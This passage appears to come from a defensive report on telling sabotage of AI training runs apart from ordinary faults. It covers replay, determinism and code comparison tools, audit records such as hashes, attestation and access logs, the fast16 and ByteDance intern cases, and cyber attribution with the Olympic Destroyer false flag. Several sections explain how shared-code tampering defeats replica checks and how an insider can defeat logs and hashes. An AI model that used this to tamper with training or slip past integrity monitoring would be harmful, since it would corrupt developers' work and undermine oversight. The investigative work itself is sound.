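Monitoring the loss is not enough, because it can miss errors in a model's computations. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in these computations by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. They estimate that if a GPU visibly disturbs the loss only once in 10,000 steps, conventional replay would use nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run.

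### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changes the time per step by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%. SDCHunter adds less than 4% to the running time. These figures exclude the engineering work, which included rewriting GPU routines whose results depended on timing. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also work at ByteDance, consider full determinism too burdensome for most production systems, and perhaps impossible, because a single library upgrade can undo it. Their system controls only the avoidable variation and treats any that remains as a possible bug. Determinism therefore seems to add little running time once built, but building it takes substantial engineering work, and an operator who hasn't done that work before an incident can't replay the incident exactly.

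Lei and colleagues check computations while training continues. Their system is also called Aegis, but it has no connection with Alibaba's. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication. If **1** is a column of ones, then

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product AB. The right side gives the same totals with much less computation, so a large mismatch suggests an error. The system queues suspicious results and uses otherwise idle GPU time to replay them exactly. Over 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days. Most of the incidents had set off no alarm in the training software.

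All the faults that Lei and colleagues found were permanent and recurred on the same device, but none recurred every time. When they trained a small model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs ranged from ones that failed in every replay to ones that failed about once in 100 million. If a GPU fails in a fraction p of replays, the probability that n independent replays all come out clean is

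(1 − p)ⁿ

If a faulty GPU makes an error in a fraction p of replays, an investigator would need about 3/p replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. This is 300 replays for a GPU that fails 1% of the time, and 300 million for the rarest defects. A mismatch in a properly controlled replay is strong evidence of a fault, but a match is only weak evidence that the hardware is sound.

### Comparing versions of the code

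If healthy machines reproduce the failure, investigators next examine the software. OpGuard, a system by Zhou and colleagues, compares the failed run with one that uses different code for the same computation, such as an older release or a version without a new feature. Both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and random choices. OpGuard finds the first operation at which their numbers differ, usually well before any visible change in the loss.

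ByteDance used OpGuard on 20 failures that engineers had struggled to explain. In the 11 with reliable time records, manual diagnosis had taken between four hours and 14 days, while diagnosis with OpGuard took 5 to 30 minutes. The shorter times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent examining the results and leave out the replay itself, so the comparison favors OpGuard a little. Still, the system located faults that people had failed to find in a week. In the 14-day case, a faulty chip had changed a single bit and sent data to the wrong part of the model, which had looked to engineers like a software error.

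Engineers can also look for bugs before they show up in the loss. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which automatically infers rules that correct training should obey and raises an alert when a run breaks one. It detected 18 of 20 real errors that the researchers reproduced. *TTrace* (2025) compares a program written for many GPUs with a trusted reference version before the main run begins. One bug it describes became visible in the loss only after 4,000 steps. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, *TTrace* flagged 11 of the 20 ByteDance failures but missed very small corruptions, because it treats differences below a threshold as harmless.

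If somebody altered the code six months ago, comparing the current version with last month's release won't reveal the alteration, because both contain it. An investigator who suspects sabotage needs a reference version from before the suspected attack, stored where the attacker couldn't have changed it.

### Where replay stops

Replay can show whether a fault follows a particular device or version of the code, but not why the fault is there. One of the ByteDance failures came from a GPU routine that lacked an instruction to wait for other operations to finish. A careless programmer or a saboteur could have left that instruction out, and the replay would have looked the same. The seven-year-old PyTorch bug would be easy to clear of suspicion, but only because it had been in public code since long before the run it damaged.

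Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of replicas fails if every replica is wrong in the same way, but they consider this unlikely because chips develop defects independently. That assumption is reasonable for worn chips but not for sabotage. A change to the shared code reaches every machine, so the replicas produce the same wrong numbers and matching hashes. Tampered data or a tampered checkpoint has the same effect because every replica loads it. The designers of fast16, malware that falsified engineering calculations, exploited a similar weakness in checking one computer's answer against another's.

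A fault that follows one device could come from wear, but somebody could also have damaged the device or altered its firmware, the low-level software stored on it. Engineers can install a trusted copy of the firmware and repeat the replay, but if the fault is intermittent, they may need hundreds of attempts to tell whether it is gone. If sabotage is a serious possibility, the operator should keep the suspect device unchanged until somebody has copied and examined its firmware. Operators normally repair or replace a faulty device quickly, which may destroy the only evidence.

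### Records of code and configuration

Investigators have to look for evidence of intent in records, usually most usefully in the history of the code and the settings used for the run. A version-control system stores each change with a date and an author, and links it by hash to the changes before it. Altering an old entry changes the hashes of all the later ones, so a comparison with other people's copies will reveal the alteration. These records can prove that a particular line entered the code on a particular day through a particular account, but not who was using the account. The author's name is often text that the user typed, unless the company requires a cryptographic signature.

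Keeping a history of code changes adds little work, because software teams need one anyway. Requiring a second person to approve each change is more of a burden, because it delays urgent repairs. Wan and colleagues note that engineers keep changing the code throughout a training run that lasts months. Almost any failure will therefore follow some recent change, so timing alone is weak evidence of sabotage. A change whose description doesn't match its contents deserves more attention, particularly if the author bypassed the usual review.

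Settings are often harder to trace because an engineer may type them directly into a command or edit a file on one machine, which leaves no record in the version-control system. An administrator may also be able to rewrite the system's central history. Copies that other people control reduce that risk, but only if someone compares them with the central history.

Machines run compiled programs rather than the source code that people review, so an investigator also has to establish which source code produced the program. A build system can sign each program it produces and record the source code it used. A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved the program and that nobody has changed it since, but the source code may still have been harmful or the build system insecure. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code during the build,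 and the company signed the result and sent it to customers.

A stronger check is to build the program again on a separate system and confirm that the two files are identical. That takes considerable work, because dates, file paths and compiler versions can make the files differ even when no one has tampered with them. An insider who controls the source and both build systems could still defeat the check.

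### Checkpoints, data and firmware

An operator can calculate a hash of each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash again before loading. A mismatch proves that the file changed in between, but a failing disk can cause this as well as tampering. The type of change is better evidence of the cause. A disk fault typically leaves damaged or unreadable blocks, while a valid checkpoint with different parameters suggests that a person or program wrote it. Storage logs may then identify the account used.

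The main burden of hashing is reading the files, which can total terabytes for the largest models. A hash can also reveal only changes made after the operator calculates it, so it will not show that a checkpoint was already corrupt. Likewise, a matching hash for a training data file shows that the file is the one the company collected, but not that its contents were sound. An insider who can replace a file of either kind and its stored hash will leave no mismatch, so the hashes belong on a separate system with different administrators.

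Hardware attestation extends this check to the machines. When a server starts, it records a hash of each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware. A security chip signs the list with a key that should never leave the chip, and another computer compares the list with approved values. Some recent datacentre GPUs can produce similar signed reports about their own firmware. This evidence helps when a fault follows one device, because unapproved firmware would make wear a less likely explanation.

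Attestation usually covers only what a machine loaded when it started, so it may miss changes made while the machine is running. It doesn't detect worn circuits or flaws in software the company has approved. The operator has to update the list of approved versions whenever firmware changes on any type of machine, or legitimate updates will cause false alarms. Whoever controls that list can approve a harmful version, so changes to it also need an independent record.

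### Access, power and cooling logs

Access logs connect a change to the account that made it. They can record when somebody logged in, from which computer, and which commands they ran. If a checkpoint changed at 02:14 and only one account had permission to write to it then, the investigator has a short list of people to interview. Individual accounts are less convenient than shared ones during an emergency, and detailed logs take storage and staff time, but without these measures the investigator may establish that somebody damaged the run and be unable to identify who did it.

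Sabotage by insiders is harder to identify because their access is legitimate. ByteDance, for example, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. An insider's login is normal, so the investigator has to consider whether the work done during it was normal too. Administrators may also be able to delete logs from the machines they manage. Sending each log entry immediately to a system they don't control makes deletion much harder, and linking the entries by hash makes gaps visible.

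Logs may be missing because someone deleted them, or because a server crashed or a disk filled up. The investigator should check whether other services on the same machine stopped logging at the same time. If they all did, an outage is the likely explanation. If only the access records are missing, and only for the minutes around the change, deliberate deletion becomes much more plausible.

Logs from power and cooling controllers can help explain why many machines failed together. They may show that a pump stopped before temperatures rose, which points to mechanical failure, or that an account had changed the target temperature. They can also rule out heat as the cause if the GPUs failed before the temperature changed.

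These logs are often worse than server logs. A controller may keep only a few days of history, record a command without the user's name, or belong to the landlord rather than the company running the job. An intruder who takes over the controller may also be able to falsify its readings. GPUs have their own temperature sensors, so investigators can compare the readings if the clocks agree. A conflict could still mean a broken sensor, but investigators need to explain why a controller reported cool air while hundreds of GPUs reported overheating.

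All these records are much more valuable as evidence when different people control them. One administrator may be able to change a file, its hash and the local access log, but would find it much harder to make those changes agree with a colleague's copy of the code and a log on a system the administrator can't reach. To put a likelihood ratio on a discrepancy, the investigator also needs to know how often it turns up in ordinary failures, and a company that never examines its records after routine crashes won't have that information.

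Operator error is usually the hardest cause to separate from sabotage, because in both cases a person made the change, often with permission. The person's later conduct can help distinguish the two. Someone who has made a mistake may hide it out of embarrassment, but has no reason to repeat it after colleagues have repaired the damage. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each cause works, since nobody has measured these frequencies. Most of the observations are compatible with sabotage, but only concealment and repetition clearly favour it over the other causes.

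| Observation | Hardware fault | Software bug | Operator error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas disagree, and the error recurs on one device | Expected | Unlikely | Possible, if someone misconfigured that machine | Possible, through altered firmware or physical damage |
| Loss spikes move between steps when engineers repeat the run | Expected | Possible, with a race condition | Unlikely | Possible |
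| Healthy machines all fail at the same step | Unlikely | Expected | Expected, with a wrong setting or bad data | Possible |
| Replicas agree, but trusted older code gives a different result | Unlikely | Expected | Possible, with a wrong version or setting | Possible, through a planted change |
| A checkpoint no longer matches its hash but still loads normally | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, if someone overwrote it | Expected, if the attacker altered the checkpoint |
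| A machine runs firmware that nobody approved | Unlikely | Possible, if the update system failed | Expected, after an unrecorded update | Expected, if the attacker altered the firmware |
| Many GPUs overheat after someone changes a cooling setting | Unlikely | Possible, if the controller misapplied the change | Expected | Possible |
| Only the access records around a change are missing | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, if someone hid a mistake | Expected, if the attacker could delete them |
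| The same account repeats a harmful change after its repair and hides it again | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Expected in a sustained campaign |

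## Two cases of sabotage amid ordinary failures

Few cases of covert sabotage of computing work are public, but two come close to what an AI developer might face. Fast16 is malware from 2005 that made engineering simulations give wrong answers, and nobody publicly explained what it did for more than 20 years. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. In both cases, the people whose work went wrong had more obvious explanations than sabotage.

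### How researchers found fast16

No victim has publicly reported fast16. Its name became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained a list of drivers, low-level programs that run as part of the operating system. The list helped NSA operators recognise and avoid clashing with other hackers' software on computers they had broken into. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

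That October, somebody uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal, a site that runs suspicious files through many antivirus programs. According to the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the file sat unnoticed for two years until Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne came across it. He and an independent researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, failed for years to work out its purpose, and made progress only when they used AI to decipher the code. They published their analysis in April 2026 as SentinelOne's *fast16*. Even then, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main file, and with limited confidence.

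The developers had compiled that file on 30 August 2005. Such dates are easy to fake, but other details fit. The driver doesn't run on Windows 7 or later, and the malware looked for security products of the early 2000s.

Fast16 altered certain programs as the computer read them from disk into memory. The stored copy stayed intact, so an engineer who examined it on a clean machine would have found nothing wrong. The malware recognised its targets with 101 rules, each describing a short pattern of program code. The researchers used these rules to search a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, all specialised programs for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. One of the strongest matches was LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions.

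The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that LS-DYNA was a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. Symantec, a security company that had also analysed Stuxnet, found that the malware interfered only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 g/cm³. Uranium's density is normally about 19 g/cm³. According to Symantec, it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion, in which explosives compress the core of a nuclear weapon.

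Investigators can be certain that the program fast16 was deliberate because it copied itself across a network, checked for security software and then changed one narrow kind of calculation. But they know little about whom it reached or how much harm it did.

### Why the victims would have blamed the software

An engineer who doubts a result may repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 spread to other machines on the same network, so the second computer would give the same wrong answer. The idea was "to drive these people nuts", Guerrero-Saade told Fountain (2026) in *Researchers find malware*, an NPR report. The engineers would have taken the matching results as good evidence that both computers were working, and would probably have suspected the design or the simulation software instead.

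As SentinelOne points out, a calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage. A computer on the same network might also have done so if it ran one of the 18 security products that Fast16 checked for, because the malware normally did not install itself on those machines, presumably to avoid detection. The engineers could then have had one computer whose results differed from all the others, though they would still have had to guess which results were right.

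Ordinary checks on the software would not have exposed the malware. LS-DYNA would have given correct results for a car crash, or for a conventional explosive acting on steel, because neither simulation met the malware's conditions. Similarly, Alibaba's small test packets passed through its faulty network switch. The engineers may also have had no physical experiment to compare with their simulations. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear proliferation, believes that the target was Iran and that its weapons research at the time consisted only of computer modelling.

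One detail of the code suggests that the engineers did blame the software. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. The attackers seem to have added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Perhaps the engineers went back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and the attackers then adapted the malware to match. Zero Day adds that the attackers may have been receiving regular intelligence about which version the engineers were using.

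This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It assumes that the developers added the groups in the order in which they appear, and Symantec presents it as anecdotal. The attackers might also have supported an older version because they had discovered another computer that still used it. But if the inference is right, each change of version could have made the problem disappear until the attackers added support for that version. Changing versions was a sensible experiment, and it would have given the engineers real but misleading evidence of a software bug.

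If they were the Iranian team, they also had plenty of ordinary reasons to expect bad results, so a simulation in which the bomb failed would not have surprised them much. Documents that Israel obtained in 2018 describe a weapons programme already struggling with design problems and a lack of scientific knowledge before 2003. Albright thinks those problems probably persisted while fast16 was active.

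### What the false results looked like

Experts disagree about what fast16 made the engineers see. In Zero Day's account, which draws on interviews with Albright and two Symantec researchers, fast16 made sound designs look like failures. As the simulated core neared the point where a chain reaction would begin, false figures showed too little pressure. The engineers might then have added explosives or revised their equations unnecessarily. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and damaged morale, but he doubts that the false figures ever caused a real device to explode in an unintended way.

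Symantec's written report is more cautious and leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or plain anomalies. When Symantec's researchers ran a tampered simulation to a density of 33 g/cm³, the material compressed more than it should have, which could make a poor design look good.

The two accounts may differ because the effect of a false value depends on whether the simulation reuses it. If the value appears only on a graph, the engineer sees low pressure and concludes that the design has failed. A simulation works in small steps, each starting from the results of the last. If the false value enters the next step, the simulated uranium pushes back less than it should, and the explosives squeeze it further. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April 2026, found that the altered values did go back into the part of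 the program that solves the equations, which favours Symantec's result. If that result is right, the engineers would have seen low pressure with surprisingly strong compression, which might have looked wrong to a specialist.

Whether they noticed also depends on the size of the error. In LS-DYNA, the malware reduced the reported stress along a straight line, from its true value at 30 g/cm³ to 1% of it at 60. At a density of ρ, therefore,

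reported stress ÷ true stress = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

The reported stress is 3.3% too low at 31 g/cm³ and about 10% too low at 33. Albright thinks reductions of 1–5% would have looked normal, but the formula's reduction exceeds 5% just above 31.5 g/cm³. The settings for AUTODYN produce errors between 6% and 27% at 33 g/cm³, depending on the version, and another routine cut its outputs to a tenth all at once. So the tampering was probably subtle in some simulations and obvious in others. Symantec suggests that the attackers may simply have wanted to impair the software, "sometimes noticeably".

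The engineers in 2005 had only results that didn't make sense and no code to study, but even analysts who had the code struggled to work out what fast16 was meant to do. Reversemode, writing before Symantec had identified the material, guessed that fast16 made something look stronger than it was, so that it would later break in use. Reversemode had found the value 19.0 in the malware's settings but could not tell what it measured. The value matches the normal density of uranium.

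### Iran as the probable target

No public evidence identifies a specific simulation that fast16 corrupted. The evidence that Iran was the target is circumstantial. Academic publications describe both programs being used there, and the malware dates from a period when intelligence agencies believed that Iran was modelling nuclear explosions. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which reprints the opening of the institute's analysis, adds that the targeted material was far denser than the metals commercial users normally study. That makes a civilian target unlikely, but it doesn't show which country was targeted. Albright says he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

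There is also some doubt about how much work Iran was doing that could be sabotaged. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it resumed on a much smaller scale.

Who wrote the malware is also an inference. Zero Day considers the United States, Israel or another ally likely. The strongest clue is the leaked list, but it shows only that the NSA knew of the driver and didn't want its operators to interfere. SentinelOne also found markers from an old version-control system that was rare in Windows software by then. These markers suggest programmers trained in older, high-security environments of the kind common in government work. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware "probably US in origin" and treats its use against Iran as established,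 which is firmer than the evidence allows. When Fountain asked, the CIA and the NSA declined to comment and the Israeli military didn't reply.

If Iran was the target, fast16 was probably part of the same campaign as Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet hid the damage by showing the operators normal readings while their machines were breaking, whereas fast16 corrupted calculations and left the equipment alone. According to Zero Day, an agent installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007, and it stayed hidden for three years, until it spread beyond the plant and crashed other computers. It kept doing harm after its discovery, because engineers now suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. Zetter doesn't say how much time they lost to this, but most glitches in a large plant have ordinary causes, so many of their suspicions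 must have been wrong.

### The ByteDance intern

On 18 October 2024, a message spread through groups on the Chinese social media platform WeChat, claiming that an intern had planted destructive code in a technology company's model training. ByteDance confirmed the next day that something like this had happened at the company. Accounts of the case tend to mix the company's statement, its later lawsuit, press reports and rumour, which are not equally reliable.

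ByteDance said an intern on its commercialisation technology team had maliciously interfered with the team's model training. The company said it had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university, and that the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large models. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, and Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, both report this statement.

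The lawsuit became public in late November. ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court had agreed to hear the case, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. No verdict seems to have reached the press, so the company's claims about the intern remain allegations.

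The WeChat message claimed that the attack had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both claims "seriously exaggerated" but gave no figures. Rogelberg's headline puts the damage at $10 million, although the article attributes that number to social media posts. ByteDance sued for about a ninth of that, which may differ from what it lost. Other posts said that the intern had attended meetings about the faults while pretending to know nothing. Nobody has confirmed this, but if true, it would be strong evidence of intent, and the meetings would have let a saboteur hear what the investigators suspected.

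The most useful report for an investigator comes from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, which Wu summarises. Jiemian reported that the intern exploited a weakness in software from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to put harmful code into the team's shared models. Training became unstable and produced disappointing results, and a ByteDance machine-learning team could not find the cause. If this is accurate, the sabotage resembled the loss spikes and instability that engineers routinely attribute to bugs or bad hardware. Wan and colleagues describe records in which ByteDance's engineers attributed ambiguous failures to either infrastructure or user code. They would presumably have classed the intern's interference as user code until somebody suspected it was deliberate.

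ByteDance has not made public how it discovered the interference. Neither Wu nor Rogelberg explains it, and neither quotes a reply from the intern. The decisive evidence could have been an access log, a comparison of code versions, a colleague's suspicion or a confession. ByteDance must have been fairly confident to dismiss the intern, inform a university and go to court, but outsiders cannot check whether its confidence was justified.

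### How the cases differ

| | Fast16 | The ByteDance intern |
|---|---|---|
| Time before discovery | More than 20 years before a public explanation; unknown for the victims | At most about three months, if the tampering began in June |
| Access the saboteur needed | A way into a secure network, and expert knowledge of nuclear weapons and the simulation software | An intern's ordinary access to shared models |
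| What the victims probably believed | The design or the simulation software was at fault | The training was unstable for some technical reason |
| What gave it away | A leaked NSA list and an uploaded copy of the malware | Not public |

Whoever wrote fast16 had to learn from outside which programs the victims ran, which versions they used, and what a plausible result looked like. Vikram Thakur, one of the Symantec researchers, called the effort involved "massive". An intern learns these things at work but is easier to identify. An intern's name is on the company's staff list and probably in its access logs, so once the company knows that the damage was deliberate, it has a short list of suspects. Experts are certain that fast16 was deliberate but still can't say who wrote it. ByteDance named a culprit within weeks of the last alleged tampering, though it has not published its proof.

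In both cases the harmful code was apparently in something many computers shared, a whole network in the fast16 case and, if Jiemian is right, a set of common models at ByteDance. Comparing affected machines with each other would therefore have shown no difference.

Both cases also became public through outside events, and might otherwise have stayed unknown. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and said nothing until rumours spread in October. Fast16 became known because thieves published a secret list and somebody uploaded the file.

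### What the unknown cases might look like

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed some filter without allowing for those that didn't. Before anyone can study a case of sabotage, somebody has to notice the damage or find the tool, recognise it as deliberate, and let the public know. The cases that drop out along the way probably include more skilful attacks and more secretive victims than those that remain.

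The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 100 clumsy acts of sabotage and 100 skilful ones, and that 50 of the clumsy ones became known but only 2 of the skilful ones. About 96% of the known cases would then be clumsy, and anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that saboteurs are nearly always careless.

Estimates of how long sabotage stays hidden have a similar problem. The public can know by now about sabotage of a 2024 training run only if it came to light within about two years. A case that takes as long to surface as fast16 did will not appear until the 2040s. The ByteDance interference, which may have lasted only a couple of months before its discovery, is therefore poor evidence that such interference usually comes to light quickly. The list of known cases can also change abruptly. SentinelOne calls fast16 the first operation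 of its kind, yet anyone compiling a history a month before its disclosure would have left it out.

None of this proves that many undiscovered cases exist, because the list of known cases would also be short if there were no hidden sabotage. Attempts that fail without doing damage are missing from the list too, so the known cases could make sabotage look more effective than it usually is. Fast16 might have achieved little, since the claims about delay and lost morale are all guesses about people nobody has interviewed.

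Survivorship bias doesn't weaken lessons that need only one example. Fast16, for instance, shows that every computer on a network can agree on an answer that somebody has falsified. Lessons about what is typical, such as which traces saboteurs usually leave, are much less secure. A search that finds nothing halves the odds of sabotage only if such searches find traces in half of all sabotage cases. If that figure comes from saboteurs who were caught, it is probably too high. If the true share is one in ten, a search that finds nothing lowers the odds by only a tenth, and the investigator should be almost as suspicious as before.

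## Who did it: attribution and deniability

An investigator can be certain that somebody attacked a system without knowing who did it, as the fast16 case shows. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out or ordered an act, depends largely on evidence from outside the damaged system.

### How, what, who and why

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three layers, rather than a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the technical layer, analysts use logs, network addresses and malicious code to establish how the attack worked. On the operational layer, they combine these findings with other information, such as the political background, and compare explanations of what the attackers were doing. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and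 how to respond.

A technical investigation might find logs showing that someone used a rented server to change a checkpoint. If the same server was used in earlier break-ins at chip companies, operational analysts might link the change to a known hacking group. Whether a government told the group to make the change is a strategic question, and the server may hold no evidence that settles it.

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow at each layer, because the questions become broader and the answers rely more on judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the investigator is 90% sure the change was deliberate, 80% sure that if it was deliberate, the group made it, and 70% sure that if the group made it, a government ordered it. The probability that the government ordered sabotage is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. An official who hears only the 70% will think the case is much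 stronger than it is.

Rid and Buchanan would distrust this calculation, because they insist that nobody can reduce attribution to a formula. They want analysts to express likelihood in words and admit what they don't know. The figures are guesses, but whatever figures the investigator chooses, it can't be more probable that a government ordered an attack than that an attack took place.

An intercepted order to damage the run would raise all three probabilities at once. This is why the range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture, matters so much. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and American universities that came to light in 1998. The evidence at first overwhelmed the FBI. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see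 whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. These sources allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

A company trying to identify a saboteur has mostly its own logs to work from. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence, so an AI developer would probably need a government's help and might have to take some of the evidence on trust. In 2012, for example, the American defence secretary Leon Panetta described a destructive attack on the Saudi state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, but gave no evidence connecting the two.

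Investigators also need a reason to begin. Rid and Buchanan point out that companies and agencies often don't investigate a breach that did no obvious damage. Sabotage that looks like a routine failure goes unnoticed, so nobody looks for the person behind it. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have attributed much of the significant cyber activity, but that record can include only the operations that somebody noticed.

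### Clues from a training cluster

Checking who had access is usually the fastest way to narrow the list of suspects, and insiders have the most access. Rid and Buchanan found that insiders were the most common cause of the few known cases of successful sabotage of industrial control systems. They also think an insider is more likely to have helped when an attack required proprietary knowledge that is hard to get.

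Most training software at the leading companies is private, so a harmful change that fits the code well suggests that whoever made it had read that code. Stuxnet's developers similarly needed precise details of the motors and centrifuges at Natanz, and probably centrifuges of the same type for testing, which ruled out almost everyone except a few governments. A change that relies on code written last week suggests current access, while one that fits only last year's version could follow from an old theft. This evidence is hard to fake because attackers can't use details they don't know, though they can pretend to know less than they do.

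Timing is easier to manipulate. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the operators' malware checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime. Investigators often use such patterns as supporting evidence, although Rid and Buchanan say they are easy to fake. This evidence would be even weaker in a company whose engineers monitor a training run around the clock from several countries.

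Reused tools help identify an attacker only if few people have them. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. Even a rare tool may identify only its supplier, since the security company FireEye found suppliers that provided the same software to several hacking groups.

A careless individual sometimes reveals which organisation was behind an attack. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced an online nickname to a man whose photo album showed military hats and the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find that case convincing but warn that a personal link may not be enough by itself to show that an organisation was responsible. For example, an employee of a foreign ministry might damage a training run out of private anger.

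Only a witness, a document or an intercepted conversation is likely to show who gave an order. Without one, investigators tend to rely on what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials learning that a few local Shia activists carried out an attack, then assuming that Iran directed them. An AI company could make the same mistake about an engineer born in a rival country. The engineer's birthplace may make recruitment by that country a little more likely, but it isn't evidence that recruitment happened.

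### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018 a cyberattack on the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Analysts named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found clues pointing to different countries. SecurityWeek reported resemblances to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and to a group widely believed to work for Russia, while another company's study of reused code found links to China. By 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had warned that the mixed clues might be a false flag, evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's.

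The best clue pointing to North Korea was a Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools normally add to each program they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each produced. Securelist's *The devil’s in the Rich header*, by researchers at Kaspersky, reports that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. The header indicated that the component was built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998.

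The rest of the component contradicted the header. It referred to a library that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers concluded that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file. They also found another copy of the wiper with a genuine header. If its date is accurate, the attackers built it less than two hours after attacking hotels in Pyeongchang, and they may have forgotten to forge the header in their hurry.

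Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) adds that the North Korean attackers had protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123". This is weaker evidence than the false build record, because a careful group might sometimes use a weak password, but a genuine build record can't list tools that weren't used to build the program. Other analysts with a copy of the file could also check the contradiction themselves without having to trust Kaspersky, a Russian company.

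Even a small risk of forgery can greatly weaken a clue. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators think an insider has a 60% chance of being responsible, State A 30% and State B 10%. They then find a tool that appears in half of State B's operations and in 1 in 1,000 of anyone else's. The probability for State B rises to 98%. But if State A plants that tool in 5% of its own operations, the probability for State B is only 76%. Now suppose the tool contains a contradiction like the one in the Rich header, and that such contradictions appear in half of forgeries and 1% of genuine cases. The probability for State A becomes about 94%.

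The last step is so decisive only because the example has a single possible forger, whereas the Olympics attack had many. Vitaly Kamluk, who then worked for Kaspersky and later helped to analyse fast16, told the Australian broadcaster SBS that he was certain of the forgery but didn't know who was behind the attack. The British government blamed Russia in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, in a statement cited by CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. A training run of weeks or months would have ended long before then. Axios had warned in 2018 that wrongly blaming North Korea could lead to sanctions or even war.

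### Denying the act and denying authorship

A sponsor of sabotage can deny that there was an attack, or can accept that there was one and deny having carried it out. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) illustrates the difference with an officer who can't reach her bank's website, gives up, and reads a few days later that major banks have suffered a huge cyberattack. An Islamist group claims responsibility, but Senator Joe Lieberman blames Iran. The officer first mistakes the attack for an ordinary fault, and after learning that it was an attack, she still can't tell who was responsible.

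Most covert action lets a sponsor hide its own role but not the act itself. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) gives the example of an assassination, which leaves somebody visibly dead. A cluster that stops several times a day for ordinary reasons lets a saboteur hide the act as well. Nobody then accuses the sponsor, so it doesn't have to issue a denial.

One altered checkpoint may be enough to end this protection by proving sabotage, and the sponsor then has to rely on the difficulty of proving who did it. A false flag helps only at that point, since a victim who blames worn hardware won't look for planted clues. Finding a false flag therefore suggests that the attackers expected, or at least feared, that somebody would recognise the attack.

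| What the victim believes | What the sponsor can still deny | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The failure was an accident | That anybody did anything | The engineers whose results fast16 falsified, if they never found it |
| The act was deliberate, but several parties could have done it | Having done it | Olympic Destroyer in February 2018 |
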